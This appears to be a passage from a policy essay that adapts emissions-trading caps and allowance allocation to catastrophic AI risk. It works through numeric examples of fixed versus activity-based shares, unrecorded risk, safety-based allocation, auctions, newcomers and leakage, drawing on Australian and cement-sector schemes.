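Suppose a government decides that AI developers may together impose a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe a year. If it divides this risk into allowances that each permit a one-in-a-million chance, the budget is 1,000 allowances. The government keeps 100 for newcomers and divides the other 900 among developers A, B and C. Each developer has 100 units of activity, where one unit is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and needs 300 allowances to cover its risk. Then A doubles its activity, which also doubles its risk.

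| Rule | A receives | B and C each receive | Total issued | A's shortfall | Shortfall of B and C each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three allowances per unit, no cap | 600 | 300 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap, shares by activity | 450 | 225 | 900 | 150 | 75 |
| Cap, fixed shares | 300 | 300 | 900 | 300 | 0 |

Without a cap, the permitted risk rises to 0.12 percent a year. Under either cap, the developers have to cut their combined risk by 300 allowances. If shares depend on activity, B and C must cover half of the shortfall that A caused. If shares are fixed, A must cover all of it, either by halving its risk per unit or by buying allowances from the others.

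B and C can win back their shares by doubling their activity too. Each developer then receives 300 allowances again but needs 600, so they bid up the price of allowances until together they have halved their risk per unit. Branger and Sato cite a simulation of the American economy in which allowances cost 44 percent more when every industry received them based on output.

Under the cap with shares by activity, the reward for one more unit is

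extra allowances = (budget ÷ total activity) × (1 − the developer's share of activity)

At the start, this is 3 × 2/3, or 2 allowances. A unit costs $14 million at the computing costs used earlier, so pointless calculations become profitable when the allowance price exceeds $7 million. Suppose the price is $14 million. If only A doubled its activity with pointless calculations, it would spend $1.4 billion and gain allowances worth $2.1 billion. Once all three developers had doubled, one more unit would bring only one allowance, which would just cover its cost, so none of them would gain by adding more. They would then be spending $4.2 billion a year on pointless calculations, and each would have the same share as before. Permitted risk would at least stay the same, whereas without a cap it would rise with every calculation.

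### Risk that the regulator doesn't record

A cap limits only the risk that the regulator can measure. Suppose its tests miss a danger equal to 100 allowances at the start, so the real risk is 1,000 allowances when the recorded risk is 900. If this danger grows in proportion to activity and all three developers double their activity, the real risk rises to 1,100 while the recorded risk stays at 900. If activity instead grows 2.6-fold each year for three years, the missed danger reaches about 1,760 allowances. The real risk is then 0.27 percent a year, while the recorded risk is still 0.09 percent.

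Fixed shares reduce this problem by removing one reason to expand, but activity may grow anyway. The regulator could issue fewer allowances to leave a margin for error, or cap total compute as well. Compute would be a poor measure of catastrophic risk, but capping it would stop any missed danger that depends on compute from growing without limit.

Developers would also need to hold their allowances before they trained or ran a dangerous model, because nobody could make up for an AI catastrophe afterwards. Australian companies hand in their emissions allowances nine months after the year ends. In 2026, three sites whose operators were in liquidation or administration missed the deadline, leaving 317,000 tonnes of emissions uncovered, though another company can make up for those later.

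### Dividing the budget by safety

If the government wants to give allowances away, it could base each developer's share on its safety performance:

developer's allowances = budget × its safety score ÷ sum of all safety scores

If A, B and C all score 1, each receives 300 of the 900 allowances. If C improves its safeguards and scores 2, it receives 450 and the others receive 225 each. A's share stays the same if it doubles its compute, its users or its model's capability. The developers still compete for shares, but now by improving their safety scores.

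The score can't be an average over everything a developer does, because harmless activity would dilute it. Assessors could instead test every developer against the same set of threats, such as repeated attempts to get help with a biological weapon or to steal the model. Developers might train for those tests, so assessors would have to keep some of them secret and change them often.

A company could also split in two and collect two shares. Australia forbids companies from dividing a site to get below its threshold, and an AI regulator would need a similar rule for companies under common ownership. The regulator would also have to exclude companies that do no dangerous work. Otherwise, a shell company with excellent safeguards and no models could collect allowances and sell them.

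An auction would avoid all these problems. It would still reward safety, because a developer that cut its risk by 100 allowances would need to buy 100 fewer. The case for free shares is mainly political, since developers would probably resist an auction more. In either case, the regulator has to set the total first, and safety should affect only how that total is divided.

### Who sets the budget and who gets a share?

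Nobody has agreed on a budget, and any number is hard to defend. A risk of 0.1 percent a year adds up to about 9.5 percent over a century. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that annual risk would amount to about 8 million expected deaths a year. Australia could calculate its limit as a share of a national climate target, but AI regulators have no such target. Setting a limit per unit still means accepting some total, though nobody has to defend that total in public. At three allowances per unit, for example, 300 units of activity permit a risk of 900 allowances.

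New developers are a problem for any fixed budget. If a fourth developer needs 300 allowances, the reserve covers only 100, and the newcomer has to buy the rest or be safer than its rivals. Australia gives new gas fields that supply existing export plants a limit of zero for the carbon dioxide naturally in the gas, so their owners have to remove it or pay for all of it. A similar rule for AI would protect the budget but could keep out a newcomer that has a safer design but can't raise enough money to buy allowances.

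Developers in countries without a cap are harder to deal with. If they impose a risk worth 500 allowances, the world's total is 1,400 even if A, B and C stay within their 900. A strict cap could also push development into those countries, which is known as leakage. For example, a developer with a fixed share of the allowances could train its models there and sell its allowances at home.

Branger and Sato propose a solution to a similar problem in cement. Allowances for each tonne of cement reward companies for importing their clinker, while allowances for each tonne of clinker give them little reason to use less of it. The proposed formula is

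allowances = clinker benchmark × [clinker made + (standard clinker share − actual clinker share) × cement made]

Suppose the clinker benchmark is 0.8 allowances per tonne and the standard clinker share of cement is 75 percent. A company that makes 1,000 tonnes of cement from 750 tonnes of its own clinker receives 600 allowances. If it imports all the clinker, it receives none. If it replaces 50 tonnes of clinker with slag, it still receives 600 allowances but needs 40 fewer. An AI regulator could likewise withdraw a developer's free allowances when it moved dangerous training abroad. That would remove the profit from moving but not the risk from the foreign training, so limiting the world's total would still require an agreement between countries.

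Fixed shares also protect established companies. At $14 million per allowance, the 900 free allowances would be worth $12.6 billion a year to A, B and C, and a newcomer would have to buy most of its allowances from competitors, who might refuse to sell. If companies expected the government to base the shares on past activity, they would also have a reason to expand before the scheme began. The government could reduce the free shares by a tenth of their original size each year and auction the difference. After ten years every developer would buy its allowances on the same terms, and the total would have stayed within the budget.
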